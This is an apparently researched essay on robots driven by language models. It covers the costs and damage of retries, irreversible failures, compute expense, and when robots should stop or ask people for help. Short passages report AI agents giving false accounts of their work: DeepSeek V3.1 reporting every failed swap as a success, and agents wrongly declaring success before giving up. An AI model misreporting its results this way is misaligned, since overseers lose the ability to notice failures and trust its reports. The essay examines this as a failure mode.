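The 11 plug trials therefore rule out bad luck alone as the explanation, but they don't identify the missing ability because several problems occurred together. On the Panda, GPT-6 Astra grasped the plug without checking whether it could insert it from that grip, a planning error that a new grasp might have fixed. On the PiPER, the pins and socket were hard to see, and turning the plug the right way brought the arm close to its joint limits. Some attempts also ended early because a collision stopped the arm. The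 researchers report no trial in which a person steered the same arms or placed the plug in the gripper at a good angle, either of which would have narrowed down the cause.

GPT-6 Astra had a wheeled robot find a washing machine and press its "Warm" button. The robot did so in both trials, and the researchers counted both as successes, but the wash never started. The cause is again unclear. The user has to press "Start" soon after "Warm", so the robot may have been too slow, but the machine also showed an unexpected fault code in one run.

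The laundry result in AA-Robotics-Sim is too consistent to be bad luck, but its cause is hard to identify because every model used the same simulated body. The three-fingered hands may be unsuited to cloth, the simulated cloth may be unusually hard to grip, or the models may all lack the same skill. If a person steering the simulated robot got one sock into the drum, that would rule out the first two explanations.

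## What does another attempt cost, and what can it break?

Unless someone resets the scene, a robot has to start its next attempt from whatever the last one left behind, including the position of its own arm.

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) tested a small home-built arm that used two trained robot models and no language model. One model moved a cube from the table to a tray and the other moved it back, so the arm could practise without a person resetting the scene. The first model succeeded on its first try when run alone, but failed all five attempts in the practice loop. It failed because each attempt began with the arm wherever the last one had ended, while every training example had begun from the same home position. Returning the arm to that position between attempts fixed the problem.

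An arm can always go home, unless something has broken, but the objects around it can't always go back to where they were.

### Spilled liquid, a dropped peg and fallen headphones

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes two simulated episodes that no further attempt could have saved. In one, a cup tipped over early and spilled its liquid onto the table. GPT-6 Astra stood the cup up and went on pouring, but it could not recover the spilled liquid. In the other, a peg slipped from the robot's grasp and fell to the floor. The model judged the peg unreachable and parked the arms. Both episodes ended with most of the step budget unused.

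The headphones from an earlier section differ because the task was still possible after the mistake. GPT-6 Astra had hung them on their stand, then pulled them off while adjusting an earcup. The robot could in principle have hung them up again, though this would have taken more time and steps.

On the pouring task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in three of five episodes within the standard step limit, and in the same three when allowed up to ten times as many steps. On the headphones task, it made partial progress with the extra steps but never succeeded. The average headphones episode took nearly 19 hours of computation, compared with about two hours for pouring, presumably because the model always had something left to try.

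Whether a failure is irreversible also depends on the robot. A person could pick up the peg in a second. GPT-6 Astra, controlling a real humanoid, failed one of three attempts to pick up a plush toy because it dropped the toy off the table and the operators had locked the robot's waist and legs. With its legs free, the robot might have been able to fetch the toy.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that learn without resets, covers five kinds of irreversible failure:

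- An object falls off the table, out of reach.
- A motor burns out after the robot exceeds its limits.
- An object lands in a gap between two arms where neither can reach it.
- Loose material such as grain scatters too widely to gather up.
- The robot does things in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before packing it.

A longer arm or a helper would solve the first and third. The last depends on the tape, which the benchmark varies from easily peeled to permanent. A planner could avoid the wrong order by thinking ahead, but a good plan may not prevent the dropped objects, which come from imprecise movements.

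### How often attempts do damage

The earlier probability model assumed that 90% of failures leave a state from which the robot can still finish. That guess can now be compared with data from *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,301 recordings of real robots from 23 sources. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled each recording, and people reviewed about half of the labels. Of the 968 failed episodes, 90.7% ended in a state from which the robot could apparently still have finished without help.

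That is encouraging, but most of the recordings show robots lifting, placing or sorting things, and failures would probably be harder to recover from in a kitchen full of glasses and liquids. The label also means only that recovery looked possible, so the robot in the video might still have failed to recover.

Damage that doesn't end the task is much more common. Harmful events such as collisions, spills or dropped objects occurred in 33.2% of the episodes, and 31.9% contained at least one retry. Among the successful episodes, 38.9% involved harm, a retry or both, but a success rate counts these the same as episodes with neither. The figures don't show how often a retry caused the harm, since clumsy robots would have more of both.

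More attempts mean more chances to break something, and most retries fail. In Sharma and colleagues' simulated tests, about 27% of retries succeeded for GPT-6 Astra and 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same interface. These rates are weighted averages of the results for each cause of the previous failure. When the previous attempt had targeted the wrong object, no retry succeeded for any of the six combinations of model and interface, though each had at most 14 such retries.

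If each try succeeds with probability *s* and breaks something with probability *b*, a robot that keeps trying until it succeeds will break *b*/*s* things on average. If *b* were 2% (an invented figure), a robot with GPT-6 Astra's retry success rate would break something about once in every 14 successes, and one with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would do so more than once in every three. A model that succeeds more often per try therefore does less damage per success, even if each try is just as risky.

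The GPT-6 Astra report also describes tests of the model in a simulated flat where time kept running while it thought. The model received requests such as "make breakfast", without demonstrations. At an unfamiliar tap, it kept pushing the handle instead of turning it. The pushes themselves did no damage, but the water ran throughout, and the sink overflowed onto the floor. While moving a book during a tidying task, the robot knocked other things off the desk and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. A check on the book alone would miss this kind of harm. These are a few selected episodes, so they don't show how often such harm occurs.

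### Testing before an action that can't be undone

A robot can reduce the damage by testing an assumption before relying on it. In a prompt for their agents, Xie and colleagues list actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing an object, pushing it fast or pushing it towards an edge. Before any of these, they tell the agent to use one or two commands for a small reversible test, such as a short push or a partial lift, and check the result. If the task allows an action only once, the test must not be that action. This approach would suit the slipping peg, because a partial lift over the table could reveal a bad grasp while the peg is still within the arm's reach.

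The agent must first recognise that an action is risky, and models may not be good at this. Navasardyan and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models to grade the harm in video recordings as none, minor or severe. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 57.1%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Predicting damage is unlikely to be easier than judging it after it has happened, although an agent that chose the action at least knows what it is about to do.

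Choosing training data carefully can also reduce harm. The same researchers trained a small robot model on different selections of simulated recordings. With the smallest training set, the model caused harm in 40.1% of episodes when it learned from any successful recordings and in 31.9% when it learned from those with the least harm and fewest retries. The more careful selection also raised its success rate from 91.4% to 95.9%. With four times as much data, the difference in harm shrank to about two percentage points.

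### What simulated attempts cost

Simulators make recovery loops look better than they are because failed attempts do no damage to the robot and, in most simulators, the world pauses while the model generates a new plan. Simulators can capture some irreversible changes to the scene, such as the spilled liquid, but they usually leave out heat, wear, safety stops and the time a person spends watching.

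Episodes take a lot of time and computation even in simulation. An average RoboDojo episode with the extended step limit took 3.6 hours and 39 million tokens. On LIBERO-Ultra-Long, episodes took nearly two hours and about nine million tokens even at the standard limit. About 98% of the tokens were repeated input, which the provider bills at a discount, and the team estimates that a million tokens cost roughly a dollar.

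The published averages also let us estimate the computation per success. The table shows total computation, including that used in failed episodes, divided by the number of successful episodes. For the extra steps, it shows the additional computation divided by the number of additional successes.

| Benchmark | Tokens per success, standard limit | Tokens per added success, extra steps | Hours per success, standard limit | Hours per added success, extra steps |
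|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 45 million | 48 million | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Bench2Dex | 44 million | 63 million | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| DexJoCo | 10 million | 34 million | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | 11 million | 3 million | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Extra steps were well worth adding on LIBERO-Ultra-Long, where most unfinished episodes were nearly done. On RoboDojo, an added success took about as many tokens as an ordinary one, or roughly $48 worth. On DexJoCo, it cost more than three times as much, though that figure is based on only five added successes. Some token counts are incomplete, so the true costs are probably a little higher.

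Failed attempts also tend to take longer than successful ones, because they often run until the time limit. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds and failures took about 48. Five of the 11 attempts failed, and these took up 56% of the running time.

### Heat, collisions and stopped arms

Real robots add costs of other kinds. Telrandhe and Sharma recorded three for every attempt: time, human help and joint travel, which they used as a stand-in for wear. If *q* is the angle of joint *j* at time step *τ*, then

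joint travel = Σ*τ* Σ*j* |*q*(*τ*, *j*) − *q*(*τ* − 1, *j*)|

Joint travel is easy to measure, but it misses some of the strain. One robot hand reached 62 °C because its finger joints stalled during repeated grasps. A stalled joint barely moves, so those grasps would have added little joint travel while the motors heated up.

When the robot arm failed to move the cube to the tray and tried again straight away, it succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as its overall rate of 28 out of 47. Most failures apparently left the cube no harder to grasp, but the more serious ones knocked it out of reach, and a person had to fetch it.

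On other robots, a single bad contact could end the trial. In GPT-6 Astra's real-world tests, two of the three plug-insertion trials on the PiPER arm ended in a joint collision fault that the model couldn't recover from. A simulator would have let it back off and try again. A wheeled robot that navigated by camera had no collision detection, and after it hit something, GPT-6 Astra almost never planned a way out.

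Overheating ended some of the longest runs. In two trials, the model directed a wheeled robot with two arms to collect four flowers and put them in a basket. Both times the robot's torso overheated and shut down, once with no flowers in the basket and once with one. The robot might have finished if it had worked faster, but the trials don't show whether the heat came mainly from moving or from holding its posture for an hour.

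An operator also had to watch every trial while holding an emergency stop, and on one arm a person approved each movement before the robot made it. That arm folded the dark-blue cloth, so one folded cloth required more than three hours of a person's attention.

### An egg that was ready too soon

On the real humanoid, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and its two successful attempts to pick up a toy took 75 and 88 minutes. The toy stayed still throughout, unlike many things in a kitchen.

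In the simulated flat, the model monitored an egg through the robot's head camera and correctly planned to turn off the burner once the egg had set. Planning took eight seconds, but the robot didn't turn off the burner until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred.

Faster planning would have helped, but the eight-second pause was a small part of the 90 seconds. The robot spent the rest on its next actions, including reaching the control and any further pauses to plan. The hot pan would also have kept cooking the egg after the burner was off. A planner that accounted for its own delay would have started earlier, which requires predicting when the egg will be ready as well as observing it now.

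Slow replanning can also let a side effect last longer. In another run, the robot opened a refrigerator to put away milk, then began carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. Faster replanning would have shortened that time, but the main problem was that the model failed to track the open door.

In some newer tests, the environment keeps changing while the model computes its next action. The GPT-6 Astra report cites one such test from Vals AI, which uses simulated physics, and proposes the same rule for future household benchmarks.

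### Cheaper replanning

The simplest saving is to call the language model less often. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for GPT-6 Astra to use the same robot skills. In the usual method, the model calls a skill, receives three new camera images, and chooses the next call. In the paper's method, PyRUA-Lean, the model writes a short Python program that runs several skills, checks the results and retries if necessary. The program returns only the images and readings the model specified. If a recovery needs more reasoning, the model writes another program.

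They ran both versions on 700 simulated task instances:

| | One skill at a time | Short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| Model calls per episode* | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Input tokens per episode* | 788,000 | 276,000 |
| Cost per episode* | $1.63 | $0.74 |

*Average over instances that both versions solved.

Of the 132 instances that only one version solved, the program-writing version solved 96 and the other solved 36, a difference far too large to be luck. In one of the 96, both versions dropped a coffee pot, but the program-writing version worked out the pot's orientation from the shape of its lid, turned it upright and put it on the burner. Cost fell less than token use because the provider already discounts repeated input.

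These savings are in computation and may not extend to movement. The test limited model calls but not physical actions, so a program could retry a grasp many times within one call. On a real robot, those repeated grasps could overheat the hand. Both versions could also read a signal from the simulator that the task was complete, whereas a robot in a home would have to judge that for itself.

The GPT-6 Astra report tested two other ways to save tokens on RoboDojo. The first kept only the last four exchanges in full and replaced earlier ones with a summary of up to 2,000 tokens. This cut token use by 66%, and success rose from 15.6% to 21.1%, although with 126 episodes per version the rise could be due to chance. The second changed how many movements the model ordered before looking again. Always ordering four cut token use by 83% but lowered success to 11.4%. Letting the model choose between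 one and four cut token use by 55%, with success at 20.0%. These differences in success are also small, but they are plausible because a robot that looks less often will notice a slip later.

Smaller models could make each call cheaper. Si and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to write these programs. Its success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 18.8% to 44.1%, higher than that of a model nearly seven times its size without this training.

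A robot can also keep moving while the model thinks, as in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026). In an earlier evaluation in which the robot waited for the model, it was idle for 39% of the control steps in failed episodes. But in 79% of those episodes, the agent stopped before the simulation budget ran out because it gave up, wrongly declared success or reached its limit on planning turns. Using the idle time would not by itself have prevented the agent from giving up or wrongly declaring success.

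### What a faster model would change

If a robot spends 90% of a run waiting for the model, and a new model thinks *k* times as fast, the run takes

0.1 + 0.9/*k*

of its original time. With *k* = 10, the 75-minute toy trial would take about 14 minutes. Even with instant thinking it would take seven or eight, because the arm still has to move. That would remove most of the waiting, much of the time a person spends supervising, and some of the plans that go out of date. It might also have saved the flower trials, if the torso overheated because the runs were so long.

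A faster model would lower token costs only if it were also cheaper or needed fewer calls. It would not help the robot recover spilled liquid or clear a collision fault, and it could make it harder to stay within some physical limits. For example, a robot that retries a stalled grasp every few seconds gives its fingers less time to cool than one that waits a minute between tries.

A robot can also move too fast. *PREFAIL* (2026) describes a robot that carries objects on a tray-like part carrier and adjusts its speed to the estimated risk of failure, so that it works quickly and reliably. A planner could set the speed of retries in the same way, having the robot move quickly when a miss would waste only a few seconds and slowly when a miss could break a glass object.

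## When should the robot stop and ask for help?

Each attempt takes time and may break something, so a robot needs a way to decide when to stop trying. Its failures help it decide, because each one is evidence about whether the task is possible.

### What each failure reveals

Take the earlier example in which half of all tasks work 80% of the time and the other half never work. The chance that a first attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If it fails, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the task is one of the possible ones:

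(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 17%

The numerator is the probability that the task is possible and the robot fails anyway. The denominator adds the probability that the task is impossible, in which case the robot always fails. The next attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.17 × 0.8, or about 13%. After a second failure, 0.2² replaces 0.2, and both the 0.17 and the 13% drop again.

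| Failures so far | Chance that the task is possible | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

If every task worked 40% of the time, the chance of success would stay at 40% however often the robot had failed. Designers can distinguish this case from one where the chance falls after each failure by logging how often second attempts succeed, since the average success rate on first attempts is the same in both.

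The table applies only if the robot repeats the same approach. A new approach has its own chance of success, and a good diagnosis of why the robot failed can be more useful than a count of its failures.

### Weighing the next attempt

Let *s* be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, *G* the value of success, *c* the cost of trying, *b* the chance of breaking something and *L* the loss if that happens. The attempt is worth making if

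*sG* − *c* − *bL* > 0

Suppose another attempt has a 20% chance of gaining 10 points, uses up 1 point whether or not it works, and has a 5% chance of breaking something and losing 40. Its expected value is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot should stop. If nothing could break, the attempt would be worth +1. After the same number of misses, a robot might therefore reasonably keep trying to pick up a plush toy but give up on a wine glass.

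With these figures, an attempt needs at least a 30% chance of success to be worthwhile. In the half-and-half example, the robot should try once and stop if it fails. With no risk of damage, the threshold falls to 10%, and the robot should make up to two attempts. A fixed limit of three attempts would be too high in both cases.

Stopping can also mean calling someone. Let *A* be the expected value of asking a person, after subtracting the cost of the interruption. If the robot tries first, it can still ask after a failure, so trying first is better when

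*s*(*G* − *A*) > *c* + *bL*

Suppose *s* is 40% and the other numbers are as before. If *A* is 2, the left side is 3.2 and the right side is 3, so the robot should try once and then ask. If a capable helper is standing nearby and *A* is 5, the left side is 2, so the robot should ask immediately.

A robot rarely knows the quantities this rule requires, so real systems decide when to ask for help using cruder signals, which differ in the problems they can detect.

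### Asking before acting

KnowNo, an early system described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), asked for help when the language model was unsure what to do next. The model writes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. It goes ahead if one option is left and asks a person to choose if there are several.

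The threshold comes from a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. The researchers collect *N* example situations with known correct answers. For each one they compute

*κ* = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct answer)

To get the correct answer into the set at least 1 − *ε* of the time, they sort the *κ* values and take number (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. Call this value *q*. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, *q* is the 341st smallest value. (Ren and colleagues aimed slightly higher to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.)

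Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of 20% or more. Someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50% and the metal bowl 30%, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one the person means.

The guarantee holds for any language model, as long as new situations resemble the examples, because a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. In the kitchen tests, a robot using Google's PaLM 2 asked in 67% of cases. The rate was 86% with GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested without a robot.

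But the guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the robot carries it out successfully. In the kitchen, asking for help raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87% and the share of completed tasks from 51% to 76%. The gap between correct plans and completed tasks was 11 points with or without help. A robot that is certain it should pick up the plastic bowl has no reason to ask for help, even though it may drop the bowl.

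PaLM 2 is several generations old, and a current model would probably need to ask for help less often, but it would still have the same weakness. *INSIGHT* (2025) applies the idea to the robot's movements, using a VLA's uncertainty about each part of its next motion to predict whether the robot should ask for help instead of moving. This method can still miss errors when the VLA is confident but wrong.

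### Asking after something goes wrong

In *InteLiPlan* (Ly, Lu and Havoutis, 2024), a household robot asks for help when a specific check fails: the camera software can't find the object, a motion check finds no collision-free way to reach it, the request fits more than one object, or the arm's controller reports an error. The robot explains the problem, and the person replies in ordinary language. If the robot can't see a drink and the person says it is in the cupboard, the new plan starts by opening the cupboard.

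The planner is a small language model that runs on the robot itself. Ly and colleagues trained it on 300 examples. After training, it both identified the problem and wrote a suitable recovery plan 95% of the time on unfamiliar requests and objects, compared with 36% when the same model was instead given a few examples in its prompt.

They then tried it on two real robots, one on wheels and one on four legs, with ten trials per robot in each condition. Each robot produced the right plan in all ten trials when nothing was wrong, in all ten when the object was out of view, and in nine when the object was first out of view and then out of reach. These are success rates for planning. In both conditions with a problem, the problem was present before the arm moved, so the trials provide little evidence about failed grasps. The researchers tested failed grasps only by inserting a description of the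 failure into the model's input.

Verbal advice also doesn't help when the robot is physically unable to follow it. REPAIR, the system in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, lets a person take over. When an action fails, the language model can retry it or call a "help" skill. If it calls for help, it writes a request and pauses. A remote operator steers the robot through the difficult part and then reports what changed, for example that a towel is now on top of another robot. The model then updates its plan and continues.

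The researchers tested REPAIR by having two robots clear up rubbish in a mock home. One had an arm, and the other carried the rubbish to a collection point. Twelve people each took part in three 25-minute sessions, with six items to collect in each. The partly filled bottles and snack cups were easy to pick up, but empty bottles tipped over and the vision software often missed crumpled paper. The table gives the average number of items collected.

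| Who controls the robots | Easy items | Hard items | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, throughout | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| The language model, with help on request | 1.0 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| The language model, replanning alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without help, the robots collected nothing in any session. The robot with the arm typically searched again and again for an object it couldn't find, sometimes because it had dropped the object and failed to detect the drop.

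That result supports stopping at least as much as it supports asking a person for help. The researchers think the robot could grasp the easy items by itself. A robot that gave up on a lost bottle after two or three searches and moved on to the next item might have collected something without help, so a fair share of REPAIR's advantage may come from ending the repeated searches. The experiment also had no condition in which the operator fixed the problem but didn't report it, so it can't show how much the updated plan contributed.

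With only 12 participants, REPAIR's gap to full human control could be due to chance. The gap may also be larger than it looks, because everyone did the sessions in the same order and had already spent nearly an hour steering the robots by the time they used REPAIR. Some participants also gave poor help, typing instructions when they needed to take the controls or steering one robot into the other.

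### Failures that trigger no request

Each of these systems needs something or someone to notice a problem first.

| System | What starts the request | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Several next steps seem plausible | The right action, badly carried out |
| InteLiPlan | A check on vision, reach or the request fails, or the controller reports an error | The wrong object under the right label |
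| REPAIR | The robot judges that an action failed | An empty hand that the robot judges to be full |

A robot therefore never asks for help when it mistakes a failure for a success. DeepSeek V3.1 would never have called for help, because it reported every failed swap of the mug and cube as a success. A later step may fail and expose the mistake, as when REPAIR's robot looks for a bottle it has already dropped, but this can't happen if the mistake comes in the last step.

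When a robot can't detect its own mistake, a person can start the recovery. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers in a mock restaurant a tablet with one button, which signals only that something has gone wrong. GPT-4o then uses the order and the list of actions so far to infer the likely mistake and make a new plan. Most failures in this setting were misheard orders and misidentified objects, which the robot could not detect on its own.

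The robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 tasks without the button (55%) and in 43 of 50 with it (86%). The button accounts for only about half of that 31-point rise. Customers rescued eight tasks by pressing it, so without those presses the robot would have completed 35 of 50 (70%). The other 15 points are the difference between two groups of trials with different customers, and could easily be due to chance.

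Seven tasks still failed. Terashima and colleagues report eight button presses and eight recoveries, so it seems every press worked and nobody pressed the button in the other seven. Some customers didn't notice the mistake. Others, especially children, tended not to press even when the robot failed. People caught about half of the failures while watching the robot closely, and they would probably catch fewer while doing something else.

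### The burden on people

The restaurant customers seemed to like having the option to correct the robot. On average, they rated their anxiety about it at 3.1 out of 5 without the button and 2.2 with it, even though most of those who had the button never used it. The two groups were again different customers, and the robot made fewer uncorrected mistakes in the group with the button, so the button itself may not explain the whole difference.

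Requests from the robot impose more on people because the robot chooses when to make them. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. The robot had no language-model planner, but it faced the same decision about when to ask. Twenty people supervised it while also checking labels on photographs. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it asked whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In a third it followed a learned rule, under which it tended to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to make a difference.

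| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in 10 minutes | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People found the silent robot the most work because they had to keep checking whether it was stuck. Several said that the requests for help let them concentrate on the photographs. A robot that asks too rarely leaves the person to notice its failures, so fewer requests don't always mean less work.

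The learned rule resembles the inequality above, since it compares the robot's prospects on its own with the likely benefit of help. Most other systems here leave out that benefit because their designers assume that help works. Jiang and colleagues tested that assumption in simulation by returning to 40 moments and running each one twice, once with a person's guidance and once without. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with guidance.

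Human help is less reliable for fine movements. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned, and stepped in mostly when it stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's next action in only 52% to 70% of cases. People are more useful when they know something the robot can't sense. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that drops an object from too high above a surface because its depth estimate is wrong. The error is hard to detect in the camera images, but a person in the room sees it immediately.

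### Counting the assists

A robot could achieve a high success rate by asking for help at every step. When KnowNo sorted toy food on a real table, it completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore pairs the success rate with an *intervention rate*, the share of time steps in which the robot stops or requests help.

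Industrial tests more often measure the time between interventions. In PhAIL, a leaderboard that Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026, robot models move items from one bin to another, usually eight items in four minutes.

| Controller | Items per hour | Items moved in time | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
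| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

The company's point is that a robot which needs someone every few minutes saves no labour and adds "a babysitter". That is fair, but the last column is a poor guide to how often a person had to step in. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, defines it as

(average time spent per item, up to the limit) / (share of items not finished by the limit)

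A robot that stood still would spend the full four minutes on its first item and finish nothing, which gives 4 / 1 = 4.0 minutes, the same as the best model. The operator could intervene only with a safety stop, and most episodes ran out of time. According to the paper's main table, safety stops ended 2% to 19% of episodes, depending on the model. An appendix gives somewhat lower rates.

Longer runs come closer to measuring how much a robot depends on people. In *Habilis-β* (2026), Tommoro Robotics had a humanoid repeat a logistics task for an hour. A person stepped in whenever the robot ran out of time on a cycle or the operator had to abort. The company's own model went 137 seconds between interventions, which works out to about 26 interventions in the hour, and completed 124 tasks. π0.5 went 46 seconds between interventions, or about 78 in the hour, and completed 19 tasks. Per completed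 task, the company's model needed about 0.2 interventions and π0.5 needed about four.

Interventions per task are easier to interpret than time between interventions, because a faster robot attempts more tasks in an hour and so has more chances to fail. In simulation, the two models had similar times between interventions (39 and 31 seconds), but π0.5 needed about six times as many interventions per completed task as the other model.

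Even this count of assists leaves out the time people spend watching. An operator who only stands by with an emergency stop, as in GPT-6 Astra's real-robot trials, adds nothing to it. Measuring minutes of human attention per completed task would include both watching and helping.
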